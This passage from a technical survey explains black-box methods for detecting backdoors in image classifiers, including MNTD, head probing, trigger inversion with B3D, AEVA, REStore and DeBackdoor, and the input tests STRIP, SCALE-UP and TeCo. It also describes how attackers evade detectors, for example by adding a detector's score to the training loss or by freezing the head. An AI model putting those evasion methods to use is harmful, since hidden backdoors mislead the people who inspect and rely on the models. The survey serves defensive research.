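For each pixel and class, the test records the highest probability the class receives as the pixel runs through all its values. This gives one map per class, and an image classifier trained on maps from models known to be clean or backdoored decides whether a new model is clean. The idea is that a clean network responds to combinations of neighbouring pixels, so a lone pixel should have little effect, whereas a network that has learned a small trigger may react to parts of it. For traffic signs, the average map peaked at 0.08 for backdoored models and 0.03 for clean ones.

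The inspector needs class probabilities and many queries. A 28 × 28 greyscale digit with 256 possible values per pixel takes 200,704 queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet networks, would take 12.8 million even if all three colours change together. The method also still needs practice models. The main experiments used 300 clean and 300 backdoored ones for training, or 100 of each for ImageNet.

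In tests with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the method correctly classified 95.7% of MNIST models, 88.5% of traffic-sign models and 88.7% of models for a ten-class part of ImageNet. The test triggers were pictures of clothing, while the practice triggers had been random patches. With an unfamiliar architecture, the MNIST figure fell to between 76.5% and 85.2%. Huang, Peng and colleagues also report more than 95% on all-to-all backdoors. However, all their triggers were small patches. A faint picture blended over the whole image need not make the model sensitive to any single pixel, so the method may well miss it.

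### Attackers who know the detector

All three methods give the attacker something definite to train against. Suppose the attacker has a copy of MNTD's tuned images and its meta-classifier. While training the backdoored model, the attacker can send it the ten images, compute MNTD's suspicion score and add the score to the loss:

minimise L_train + λ · L_mal

L_train rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on triggered ones, L_mal is the suspicion score, and λ sets the balance between them. Xu and colleagues found that with λ = 1, the backdoored models always evaded MNTD, with negligible drops in accuracy and attack success rate.

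Their countermeasure, MNTD-robust, keeps part of the detector unpredictable. The inspector gives the meta-classifier fixed random weights and tunes only the images to suit it. The inspector can later draw new weights and tune new images without retraining the shadow models. An attacker who knows the whole procedure but not the random weights can't compute the score the inspector will use.

Against attackers who don't try to evade detection, the randomness lowers the mean AUROC over the nine tests only from 0.97 to 0.96, although blended triggers on CIFAR-10 drop from 0.95 to 0.84. Xu and colleagues then let the attacker draw their own random meta-classifier, tune images for it and train the backdoored model to evade that copy. The mean was still 0.89, with a low of 0.76 on blended CIFAR-10 triggers. They do not report the harder test of an attacker who trains against many random copies at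 once.

The same kind of attack defeated Universal Litmus Patterns. However, Kolouri and colleagues noticed that the evading models' outputs formed a group separate from those of both clean models and ordinary backdoored ones. A classifier trained on such models could probably detect them, at least until the attacker trained against that classifier too.

### Probing the final layers directly

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, use random feature vectors instead of images. They feed these vectors directly into the network's final layers, called the head, and average the probability of each class over all the vectors. If one class has an average above a threshold, the method flags the model and identifies that class as the target.

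These averages sum to 1, so with ten classes their mean is 0.1. In one set of experiments, the threshold was 0.179 for a ten-class task and 0.081 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs. The reasoning, similar to BProm's, is that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region in feature space, so more of the random points land there.

Yu and colleagues treat the head as a black box, reading its scores without using its weights or gradients. This is still a borderline case of query-only access, because a hosted service accepts images and offers no way to insert a feature vector halfway through the network. The method suits someone who has the model file, or a provider willing to accept feature vectors as input.

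With this access, the method caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, across four datasets. Inspection requires no images from the task, but setting the threshold and choosing the type of random vector require practice models. The researchers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this. Backdoors without a single dominant target require a variant that compares the whole profile of averages with that of clean models. The variant caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with 8 false alarms among 210 clean models. On clean-label attacks it caught 97.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 10%.

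An attacker can defeat the basic method by training a clean model, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor by retraining only the backbone (the layers before the head). This cut the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while the models lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Inserting the random vectors one block earlier raised the rate to 92.1% and 89.3%, but this again requires access to the network's internal layers.

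These frozen heads also matter for the theory behind BProm, because with them a backdoor can work without shifting any class border in feature space. A frozen head divides that space among the classes exactly as the clean model did, but the retrained backbone moves triggered images into the target class's existing region. BProm might still detect such a model, since a prompt acts through the backbone as well as the head, but its success would need a different explanation.

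### When the suspect is the prompt

In visual prompting, the prompt itself can carry the backdoor while the model is clean. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who pays a service to train a prompt for a public model. A dishonest service can poison the user's images before training. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% on all four models tested, and clean accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point.

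They then tested whether MNTD could detect backdoored prompts, using CLIP, a model trained on images and text, as the frozen model. They made 340 backdoored and 340 clean prompts and treated CLIP with each prompt as a separate suspect model. MNTD reached an AUROC of 1.0 when the training and test prompts came from the same mixture. It reached 0.995 when all the training triggers were in the bottom right corner and the test triggers were elsewhere.

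This is a useful check on MNTD by a different group, but the problem was easier because every suspect contained the same frozen model. The detector therefore did not have to handle the random differences between separately trained networks.

The inspector can also examine the prompt directly, without querying the model, because the user receives it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues pasted each prompt onto a black image and trained a simple image classifier with four convolutional layers to tell clean prompts from backdoored ones. The classifier was right every time in both tests. It relied on the whole border when it judged a prompt clean and on a few small areas when it judged one backdoored. Oddly, the most important areas did not overlap with where the trigger would appear.

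Both detectors needed about 60 practice prompts for stable results. Huang, Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical because a user who could train that many prompts would have no reason to buy one. This objection is fair for a single customer but weaker for a marketplace or an auditor, who could train the detector once for a given model and task and then check every prompt on offer.

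## Can the trigger itself be found through queries?

A meta-classifier returns only a score, so a model's owner who disputes it has nothing to check. A recovered trigger is better evidence, because anyone with query access can paste it on new images and count how many change class. Searching for the trigger is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse does this using the model's weights, and several later methods try to do the same, or something close to it, through queries.

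### Trigger inversion and the outlier test

The inspector does not know the target class, so the search runs once for every class. For a candidate class c, it looks for the mask m and the pattern t that minimise

Σᵢ L( f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·t), c ) + β·‖m‖₁

The xᵢ are clean images. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model f assigns to class c, so the sum is small when the patch makes f classify most images as c. ‖m‖₁ is the number of pixels that the patch covers, and β is the penalty per pixel. Suppose there are 100 images and β is 0.2. A 9-pixel patch that gives class c a probability of 0.90 on every image has a total of 10.5 + 1.8 = 12.3. A 50-pixel patch that raises the probability to 0.95 has a total of 5.1 + 10 = 15.1, so the search selects the smaller patch.

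For every class, some patch makes the model predict that class, if only because a large enough patch can cover the picture with an image of it. In a clean model, the smallest such patch should be fairly large for every class. In a backdoored model, the trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so that class's patch should be much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA all use a test based on the median absolute deviation to judge whether one class stands out.

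For example, let the smallest patches for ten classes cover 52, 48, 55, 60, 47, 50, 58, 53, 49 and 9 pixels. The test then works as follows:

1. Take the median of the ten sizes, which is 51.
2. Compute each size's distance from 51. The distances are 1, 3, 4, 9, 4, 1, 7, 2, 2 and 42, and their median is 3.5.
3. Multiply 3.5 by 1.4826, which gives 5.19. The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.
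4. Divide each distance by 5.19 to get an anomaly index. The 60-pixel patch scores 1.7 and the 9-pixel patch scores 8.1.

An ordinary standard deviation would work poorly here because the outlier inflates it. It comes to 13.6 pixels, which puts the 9-pixel patch only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. In a set of ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of four would never flag anything.

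The test assumes that most classes are clean. Suppose that four patches covered 9, 10, 11 and 12 pixels, and the other six covered 50, 52, 53, 55, 58 and 60. The median would still be 51, but the median distance from it would rise to 8 and the index of the smallest patch would drop to 3.5. An all-to-all backdoor makes every class a target, so it may leave no outlier.

### B3D estimates the gradients from confidence scores

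Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, minimising its objective by gradient descent. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces B3D, which also searches separately for each class but does not use the model's gradients. Instead, it uses natural evolution strategies, which are related to the CMA-ES search in BProm.

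Like CMA-ES, it draws candidates from a distribution and moves the distribution towards those with low losses. For example, if a single pixel's distribution is centred at 0.5, and a value of 0.4 gives a loss of 2.3 while 0.6 gives 1.9, the estimated slope is (1.9 − 2.3)/0.2 = −2, so the centre moves up. A real draw changes many pixels at once, which makes the estimate noisy, so the search has to average over many draws. If the model returned only labels, both values would usually give the same result and the estimated slope would be zero.

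Dong and colleagues tested B3D on hundreds of models trained on several datasets and report that it was effective against various attacks. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) note in *DeBackdoor* that B3D concentrates on patches and assumes a single target class, and their later tests suggest that it works against a narrower range of attacks. Against WaNet, which bends the image, B3D did better than chance only on MNIST, the simplest of three datasets. This is unsurprising, since no choice of mask and pattern can bend an image. B3D did better against LIRA, which trains a network to add faint noise specific to each image. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to LIRA's training, which also creates fixed patterns that activate the backdoor.

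### AEVA works from labels alone

Guo and colleagues designed AEVA for services that return only the predicted class. The usual search can hardly begin there, because almost no random patch produces the class in question and every candidate looks equally bad. They replace it with an easier problem. For one image x and one class c, they look for a perturbation μ, a set of changes to the pixel values, that minimises

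L( f(x + μ), c ) + λ·‖μ‖₁

where ‖μ‖₁ is the total amount of change and λ sets its price. The result is a targeted adversarial example, an image altered just enough to make the model output a chosen wrong class. Such examples exist for clean models as well, so finding one proves nothing. The evidence lies in where the changes fall.

The new objective adds a penalty on the number of changed pixels to an adversarial loss, and it is derived from the inversion loss. Pasting a trigger t onto an image x through a mask m gives x − m·x + m·t. With μ = m·t, this is x + μ minus the term m·x. Dropping that term changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of masked pixels, so the new objective is an upper bound on the inversion loss. The derivation is better read as motivation than as proof, for two reasons. It counts masked pixels by counting the non-zero entries of μ, which misses black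 trigger pixels because they have t = 0. The algorithm also solves the problem separately for each image, whereas a trigger must work on many.

#### A gradient from labels

Labels are informative only near the border between two classes, so AEVA moves each image there before it estimates anything:

1. Blend x with a real image of class c, and use binary search to find the mixture at which the label tips over to c.
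2. Add many small random perturbations to this mixture, one at a time, and query the model. Record +1 if it returns c and −1 if it does not.
3. Multiply each perturbation by its +1 or −1 and average the results. The average approximates the direction in which c becomes more likely.

Suppose the image has two pixels. The perturbations (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.7) produce class c, so each gets a sign of +1, while (−0.8, 0.5) and (−0.9, −0.3) do not, so each gets −1. The average of the perturbations multiplied by their signs is (0.83, −0.18), so brightening the first pixel favours c and the second pixel matters little. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples for the estimate and subtract the average sign from each sign to reduce noise.

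#### The peak in the perturbation map

In a backdoored model, the smallest change that makes the model predict the target class should be concentrated in the pixels that the trigger occupies. Guo and colleagues prove versions of this for a linear model and for kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels. Both proofs assume that the number of poisoned examples grows to infinity, whereas the attacker in their experiments poisons about 10% of the data. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger, covering 1.6% of the image, and plotted the size of the change at each pixel. The map for the target class had a tall spike, unlike the map for a clean class.

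They measure the spike by dividing every change by the total and taking the largest value, the adversarial peak. If the changes add up to 8 and the largest is 2, the peak is 0.25. However, 47% of the peaks for the target class fell within the range of the clean classes, so a single image would miss the backdoor almost half the time. The remedy is to perturb several images and keep the largest peak. If T is the top of the clean range, the chance that k images all stay below it is

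P(largest of k peaks < T) = 0.47^k

For k = 6 this is 0.0108, or about 1%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the six peaks are independent, but they all come from the same model, and some backdoored models may produce weak peaks on every image. Suppose the chance of a miss on each image is 0.20 for half of all backdoored models and 0.74 for the other half. The average is still 0.47, but the chance of six misses is (0.20⁶ + 0.74⁶)/2, or about 8%. The largest peak also grows with k for clean classes, so T may have to rise, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a higher T requires more images.

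The full method takes 40 images from each of the other classes and adds up the largest peak from each class to score c. For a ten-class model, this means 360 perturbations per candidate class. The outlier test then flags any class with an anomaly index above 4. The researchers chose that threshold using a held-out set of clean and backdoored models, so AEVA still relies on some practice models, although it trains no classifier on them.

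#### Results and blind spots

For each of three datasets, the researchers built 240 backdoored and 240 clean models across five architectures. They counted a verdict on a backdoored model as correct only if it named the target class and no other.

| Dataset | Backdoored models correctly identified | Clean models correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
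| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The attacks were opaque patches, partly transparent patches, clean-label poisoning and a less visible trigger. AEVA scored lowest on opaque patches on CIFAR-10, at 86.7%. In that case its AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.976 for Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, AEVA scored higher than Neural Cleanse, with 0.988 against 0.956. The CIFAR-10 models were at least 90% accurate on clean images, so they are more realistic test cases than the models in the MNTD experiments, which were 61% accurate.

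AEVA weakens when the trigger is large, because the perturbation spreads out and its peak shrinks. On Tiny-ImageNet's 64 × 64 images, it identified at least 71.7% of the backdoored models when the trigger was smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, about 5% of the image, but failed with larger triggers. On CIFAR-10, it identified at least 78.3% when there were fewer than three target classes. With three or more, the outlier test broke down for the reason shown above. Using several triggers for the same class also lowers AEVA's accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 81.7% with two patches and 48.3% with three. Adding up the five largest pixel values instead of using only the largest raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%.

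Guo and colleagues reply that large triggers are impractical because a strong one is visible and a faint one makes the model fragile. To show this, they planted a faint trigger covering the whole image, then added slight random noise to clean images. The backdoored model misclassified 67.8% of the noisy images, compared with 0.2% for a clean model, so a simple noise test would expose the backdoor. The argument is much weaker for a trigger covering a quarter of the image, for which the model misclassified only 6.4%. It also does not cover WaNet, on which Popovic and colleagues found that AEVA performed close to chance.

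### REStore treats a working trigger as a rare event

An inspector could also guess triggers at random until one worked. Hwang and Seok (2026) calculate in *What Response Marginals Miss* that if a share ρ of all candidate triggers work, (1/ρ)·ln(2/δ) random guesses suffice for a failure rate of at most δ, provided that the inspector tests each on enough images. If one candidate in a million works and δ = 0.05, that is about 3.7 million guesses.

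Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024), in *REStore*, use a method for simulating rare events called importance splitting, which other researchers had used to certify the robustness of neural networks. It reaches a rare outcome through a series of more common ones. Applied to triggers, the general technique works like this:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 random candidates and score each by how strongly it pushes a set of images towards class c.
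2. Discard the worse half, and record the score that separates the two halves as the new minimum.
3. Replace the discarded candidates with copies of the survivors. Change each copy slightly at random, and undo any change that takes it below the minimum.
4. Repeat until the candidates work as triggers.

Each round keeps the best half, so only about one random candidate in a million (2²⁰) would be as good as the survivors of 20 rounds. The inspector has handled about 20,000 candidates, plus the attempted changes, instead of millions. The inspector can also use the number of rounds to estimate how rare working triggers are. A class is suspicious if small triggers for it are far more common than for the other classes.

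Le Roux and colleagues designed REStore to work with logits, class probabilities or just the predicted label, and it needs no gradient estimates or additional trained models. With labels alone, the natural score for a candidate trigger is the share of images that the model assigns to class c. Many random candidates would score zero, so the early rounds may have little basis for ranking them.

REStore then uses the recovered trigger to clean incoming images while the model is in service. The researchers tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CASIA-WebFace, and report that cleaning images this way works nearly as well as more complex defences. This is good evidence that the recovered triggers resemble the real ones closely enough to be useful, but only indirect evidence of how reliably the method would separate clean models from backdoored ones.

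### DeBackdoor searches one family of triggers at a time

Popovic and colleagues note that a backdoor is of little use to an attacker unless its attack success rate (ASR) is high. Their method, DeBackdoor, therefore looks for any trigger with a high ASR, whatever its size, and does not compare classes. The inspector chooses a template for each family of triggers, such as patches or warps, and searches within it. The method assumes the inspector has a small set of clean images, a single suspect model and no shadow models.

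#### A smoother version of the attack success rate

The ASR is hard to optimise directly, because a small improvement in a trigger usually changes no labels and leaves the ASR where it was. DeBackdoor replaces it with a continuous version:

cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

Here b is the number of clean images and δ(x) is the score of the target class on the triggered image minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a small change to the trigger raises δ from −4 to −3 on one image. The label stays the same, but that image's contribution rises from 0.08 to 0.14, so the search can detect that the change helped. At δ = 5 the contribution is 0.95.

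These figures treat the scores as logits. Popovic and colleagues define δ with probabilities, but then δ could not exceed 1, and the cASR could not exceed 0.65 at λ = 0.6, the value that worked best for them. They report cASR values up to 99.9%, so the implementation probably uses logits or some other scale. Logarithms of the probabilities would work equally well if the probabilities were precise, but rounding them to two decimals would turn every class below 0.005 into zero.

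#### Simulated annealing

DeBackdoor searches by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a dead end:

1. Start with a random trigger from the template.
2. Make a small random change. For a patch, this means a new value for one pixel, a new position or a new shape.
3. Compute the cASR of the changed trigger on a batch of clean images, typically 32.
4. Keep the change if the cASR went up. If it went down, keep the change anyway with a probability that shrinks as the "temperature" falls.

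At step k of s, the temperature is

T = ε·(1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

With s = 10,000 and ε = 100, for example, it falls from 0.98 at the first step to 0.08 at step 1,000 and to zero at the end. The search therefore accepts worse candidates more readily at the start than later. It runs separately for each candidate target class, so a ten-class model requires millions of queries at 10,000 steps and 32 images per step. Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing provably finds the best solution given enough steps. That guarantee does not cover a search that stops after 10,000 steps, so a failed search does not show that the model is clean.

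#### Templates

The patch template varies the position, size and pattern of a small area, and the blend template varies a faint pattern over the whole picture. For WaNet, the search is over the small grid of random shifts from which the attack computes its warp. This grid is the same for every picture, although the warp alters each picture differently. A grid with k points on each side has 2 × k × k numbers, or 32 when k is 4, far fewer than the thousands of pixel values in a blended pattern.

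LIRA uses a trained network to produce new noise for each image, so it has no such shared grid. Popovic and colleagues instead search for a single faint noise pattern, which works because of the by-product triggers mentioned earlier. The search finds a different trigger that activates the same backdoor, rather than LIRA's own.

For all-to-all backdoors, the inspector uses clean images from one source class at a time and searches for a trigger that makes the model classify them as one other class. Testing every pair of source and target classes takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs.

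#### Results, and the problem of the cut-off

The main test used models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. DeBackdoor reached an AUROC of 1.0 on blended triggers for all four datasets. It also reached 1.0 on patch triggers for every dataset except MNIST, where it scored 0.9. Overall, it outperformed B3D, AEVA, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and all 39 competition entries. The best entry had trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models. Popovic and colleagues attribute MNTD's weaker result to a mismatch between the backdoors it was trained on and those in the competition.

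DeBackdoor also reached 1.0 against WaNet and LIRA on three datasets, in both all-to-one and all-to-all versions. It caught every model whose trigger was ordinary scenery, such as a green meadow behind a ram, and raised no false alarms. FreeEagle, a detector that uses internal activations, caught 62% of these models. DeBackdoor was weaker on traffic-sign models whose backdoor applied to a single source class, catching 76% with blended triggers and 74% with colour-filter triggers.

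An inspector with a single suspect model must choose a cut-off in advance, even if the test's AUROC is perfect. The paper's standard cut-off is a cASR above 95%. The averages below come from the all-to-all versions.

| Attack and model | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, backdoored | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| WaNet template, clean | 28.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| LIRA, backdoored | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |
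| LIRA template, clean | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |

With a cut-off of 95%, most LIRA models for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs would probably pass as clean. A cut-off near 50% might separate both attacks from clean models, but the margin above clean models would be thin under the WaNet template. The inspector would need clean models to find such a value, but DeBackdoor's premise is that there are none.

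The MNIST patches show the opposite error. Some of the competition's triggers measured 10 × 10 pixels, and on a 28 × 28 picture a patch of that size can change one digit into another. The best large patches had an ASR near 100% even on clean models. When DeBackdoor output the wrong target class, it was always 8, presumably because a few strokes turn many other digits into an 8. Popovic and colleagues call such a weakness a natural backdoor, since nobody planted it.

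The DeBackdoor paper compares its method to antivirus software, which recognises the kinds of attack on its list and may miss others. Some new attacks still fit an existing template. For example, the patch template detected c-BaN, an attack whose triggers vary in pattern and position, because finding any one trigger is enough. The method can also flag a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's owner planted to prove ownership, because it behaves exactly like a backdoor.

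### What the searches recover

Hwang and Seok define "functional recovery" as finding any transformation whose attack success rate reaches a given threshold, whether or not the attacker planted it. This is the realistic goal of a query-only search, because the inspector has no original trigger to compare with the result. The search is also easier under this definition, since many patterns may activate the same backdoor. However, a pattern that works may exploit a natural weakness in the model instead of a planted backdoor.

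| Method | Output needed from each query | What the search returns | Triggers it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Confidence scores | A candidate trigger for each class | Patches |
| AEVA | Predicted label | A perturbation map for each image and a score for each class | Small patches, through the peak they cause |
| REStore | Logits, probabilities or predicted label | A trigger, which then serves to clean inputs | In principle, any family that the inspector can sample |
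| DeBackdoor | Confidence scores | A trigger for each class and template | Patches, blends, warps and faint noise |

AEVA requires the least from the service but provides the weakest evidence. Its map may show where a trigger sits, but the inspector cannot expect pasting it onto new images to change their class, because each perturbation is made for a single image.

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) argues that trigger inversion in general is effective in only a small portion of cases because its assumptions are restrictive. The results of B3D and AEVA on warped images fit this criticism. DeBackdoor relaxes the assumption about the trigger's form, but its strongest results are for attacks that match a template, and for WaNet the match extends to the grid sizes in the original paper. Some attackers also train models so that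 near-copies of the trigger fail, which removes many of the alternatives a search could find.

Few newer inversion methods work through queries alone. DeBackdoor is the latest of the five black-box methods that Hwang and Seok name as related work in their 2026 paper. A Chinese-language paper, *基于蒙特卡洛梯度估计的黑盒神经网络后门检测*, recovers triggers with Monte Carlo gradient estimates and shortens the search by concentrating its samples and stopping early. Other recent work addresses different constraints. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) search for triggers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They report up to 7.1% higher accuracy than earlier methods on a standard benchmark. They also say the method needs no training data, but that does not mean it works through queries alone. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* uses reconstructed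 triggers to make the model itself resistant, which requires changing its weights.

### Why DeepInspect and MM-BD are borderline cases

DeepInspect trains a generator, a network that outputs candidate triggers for a chosen class, and then looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. Hwang and Seok classify it as a black-box method, as Xu and colleagues did. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) appears to describe DeepInspect too, calling the method black-box and adding that it assumes unlimited queries.

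Guo and colleagues reject the black-box label for DeepInspect, and they credit Dong and colleagues with the same objection. In its ordinary form, DeepInspect needs gradients and therefore the suspect model's weights. It trains its trigger generator by backpropagating from the suspect model's output, through that model, to the trigger and then the generator. MNTD tunes its query images in a similar way, but it backpropagates only through shadow models that the inspector owns. Without the suspect model's weights, an inspector could estimate the gradients from confidence scores, as B3D does, but this would be a different and much slower method.

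MM-BD, which Hang Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does not look for a trigger. For each class c, it computes the largest possible lead of that class over all the others:

M_c = max over x of [ s_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x) ]

The s values are logits, and x can be any input, including one that looks like noise. Training on a trigger tends to make the model extremely confident in the target class, so an unusually large M_c suggests a backdoor. The method needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form.

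MM-BD again requires the weights, because it finds the maximum by gradient ascent over thousands of pixel values. Some authors class it as black-box because the formula contains only inputs and outputs. A query-only version would have to estimate the gradients from precise confidence scores. It could not compute the lead at all on a service that returns only labels, because a label does not show by how much a class won.

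## Can altering single inputs expose a backdoor?

Trigger inversion has to reconstruct a pattern that only the attacker knows. However, the attacker must send the trigger to the deployed model to activate the backdoor, so the operator can examine each image as it arrives. In an input-level test, the operator queries the model on several altered versions of the image and checks how the answers change.

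These tests assume that a trigger reacts to alterations differently from ordinary content. A photograph of a cat has many features that support the label "cat", and most alterations weaken some of them. A trigger determines the label by itself. It may still work after a change that hides the cat, such as laying another picture on top, or it may stop working after a change that leaves the cat easy to recognise, such as a shift of a few pixels.

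### STRIP overlays other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with N clean images and measure how uncertain the model is about the results:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for the nth blend, and Hₙ is the entropy of that output, which is low when the model is confident. Suppose a clean 8 blended with a 3 gives probabilities of 0.5 for "8", 0.3 for "3" and 0.2 for "5", so the entropy is 1.49 bits. If the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the model might give 0.99 for "7" and 0.01 for "8", for an entropy of only 0.08 bits. STRIP flags the image if the average entropy over the blends is below a threshold.

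The paper describes the method as checking whether an image's label stays constant when other images are blended with it. In its example, the model labels a triggered 8 as 7 whatever digit is laid over it, while its labels for a clean 8 vary. But the formula averages the uncertainty of the separate outputs and ignores whether their labels agree. If a model confidently gave every blend a different label, the image would score zero and look triggered. Blending usually leaves a model unsure about clean images, so this may rarely matter in practice.

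The operator sets the threshold from clean images alone by assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Under that assumption, 1% of clean images score below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, which is close to the paper's threshold of 0.28 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

At that rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the main CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests, which used 100 blends per image. It missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a small square trigger, although the paper claims that a 1% false-alarm rate always keeps misses below 1%. Large triggers, which weaken AEVA, did not weaken STRIP, which caught every image in a test where the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole input. It also worked against ten triggers for ten different classes.

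STRIP needs confidence scores, and several kinds of backdoor defeat it. Gao and colleagues tried a trigger that works on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean and triggered images still differed in entropy, but the team concluded that an operator with no triggered examples could not use the difference. *MISA* (2021) reports traffic-sign and clothing classifiers for which the two sets of entropies overlap so much that no threshold separates them. When the trigger lies over the main part of the picture, STRIP's overlay can disrupt the trigger, and the triggered image may have a higher entropy than a clean one.

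### SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values

SCALE-UP, which two of AEVA's authors published with other colleagues in 2023, needs only labels. It brightens the image by multiplying every pixel value and measures how often the label stays the same:

SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σₙ 1[ f(min(n·x, 1)) = f(x) ]

The sum runs over a set S of multipliers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Pixel values above 1 are set to 1, so at n = 3, pixels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.15, 0.6 and 1. A clean image of a cat might keep its label at the first multiplier, then be labeled "frog" twice and "ship" twice, for a score of 0.2. A triggered image that stays "ship" at every multiplier scores 1, which is why high scores are suspicious.

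Judging from the arithmetic, the test probably has some weak points. A white patch can disappear into a background that has also turned white, whereas a black patch stays black while its surroundings wash out, so it should remain effective. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white already, so multiplication barely changes them, and clean digits would tend to score high as well.

In Huang and colleagues' tests on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet18 network, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.742 against BadNets and 0.724 against Blend, but only 0.515 against Adap-Blend. The same table gives 1.000 against WaNet, but that figure is doubtful because the WaNet column repeats the numbers for a different attack for most detectors. Another comparison in the paper gives 0.777 against WaNet.

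### TeCo compares kinds of corruption

TeCo, also from 2023, applies ordinary kinds of damage such as blur, noise, fog and compression. It increases each one in steps and records the step sₖ at which the predicted label first changes, so labels are again enough. The score is the spread of these steps:

TeCo(x) = standard deviation of s₁, s₂, …, s_K

Suppose there are four corruptions with five levels each, and a label that never changes counts as 6. A clean image might change label at levels 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. On a triggered image, blur might erase the trigger at level 1 and noise at level 2, while fog and compression never do. This gives 1, 2, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The idea is that a clean image is about equally robust to all the corruptions, whereas a trigger can withstand some much better than others.

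Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.93 for TeCo against WaNet, 0.81 against BadNets and 0.73 against Blend. Blend's trigger, a faint picture across the whole image, may well degrade more like ordinary content than a patch does. A trigger equally robust to every corruption would defeat the test, and an attacker could try to create one by corrupting the poisoned images during training.

### Five measurements from labels

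STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo each depend on one kind of alteration. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues combine several. The operator holds 30 clean images and swaps central regions between them and the incoming image z. The first measurement, for example, is

r = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(paste(U_z, xᵢ)) = f(z) ]

where U_z is the central region of z, xᵢ is a clean image and n is 30. The other four are shares of the same kind.

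| Measurement | Alteration | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Centre of z pasted onto clean images | Results with z's label |
| Weakness | Centre of z pasted onto clean images | Clean images that keep their own label |
| Sensitivity | Centres of clean images pasted onto z | Results that keep z's label |
| Inverse sensitivity | Centres of clean images pasted onto z | Results with the clean image's label |
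| Noise invariance | Random noise added to z | Results that keep z's label |

Suppose z is a 4 with a single white pixel in the middle that makes the model answer "0". If pasting the centre of z onto the 30 clean digits turns 28 of them into "0" and leaves two unchanged, robustness is 0.93 and weakness is 0.07. Pasting the centre of a clean 4 would change far fewer labels. If the trigger is in a corner instead, pasting the centre of z onto clean digits has no effect. But pasting other centres onto z leaves the trigger in place, so sensitivity stays high.

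The method repeats this with 16 sizes of central region and 16 strengths of noise. Five outlier detectors learn the normal values from the 30 clean images, and a sixth combines their scores. Because each pasted image is used for two measurements, testing one incoming picture takes 3 × 16 × 30 = 1,440 queries, compared with 100 in STRIP's main tests.

The extra queries help detect more kinds of backdoor. Across 15 backdoors, Fu and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.992 for their method. STRIP ranged from 0.402 to 0.967 on the same models and scored higher on only one, by 0.002. The gap was largest where STRIP's assumption fails. In a model with an all-to-all backdoor, the attacker's label depends on the original class, which an overlay obscures. There, Fu and colleagues' method scored 0.938 and STRIP scored 0.457. On a WaNet model for traffic signs, the scores were 0.992 and 0.424.

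WaNet's warp spreads over the whole image, so no central region isolates it. For a WaNet model trained on CIFAR-10, the four pasting measurements alone scored only 0.508, and adding the noise test raised the score to 0.924. Moderate noise helps because it disrupts the warp before it disrupts ordinary features. This was still the hardest case, with 87% of triggered images caught at a false-alarm rate of 11%.

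### Flipping and shrinking the image

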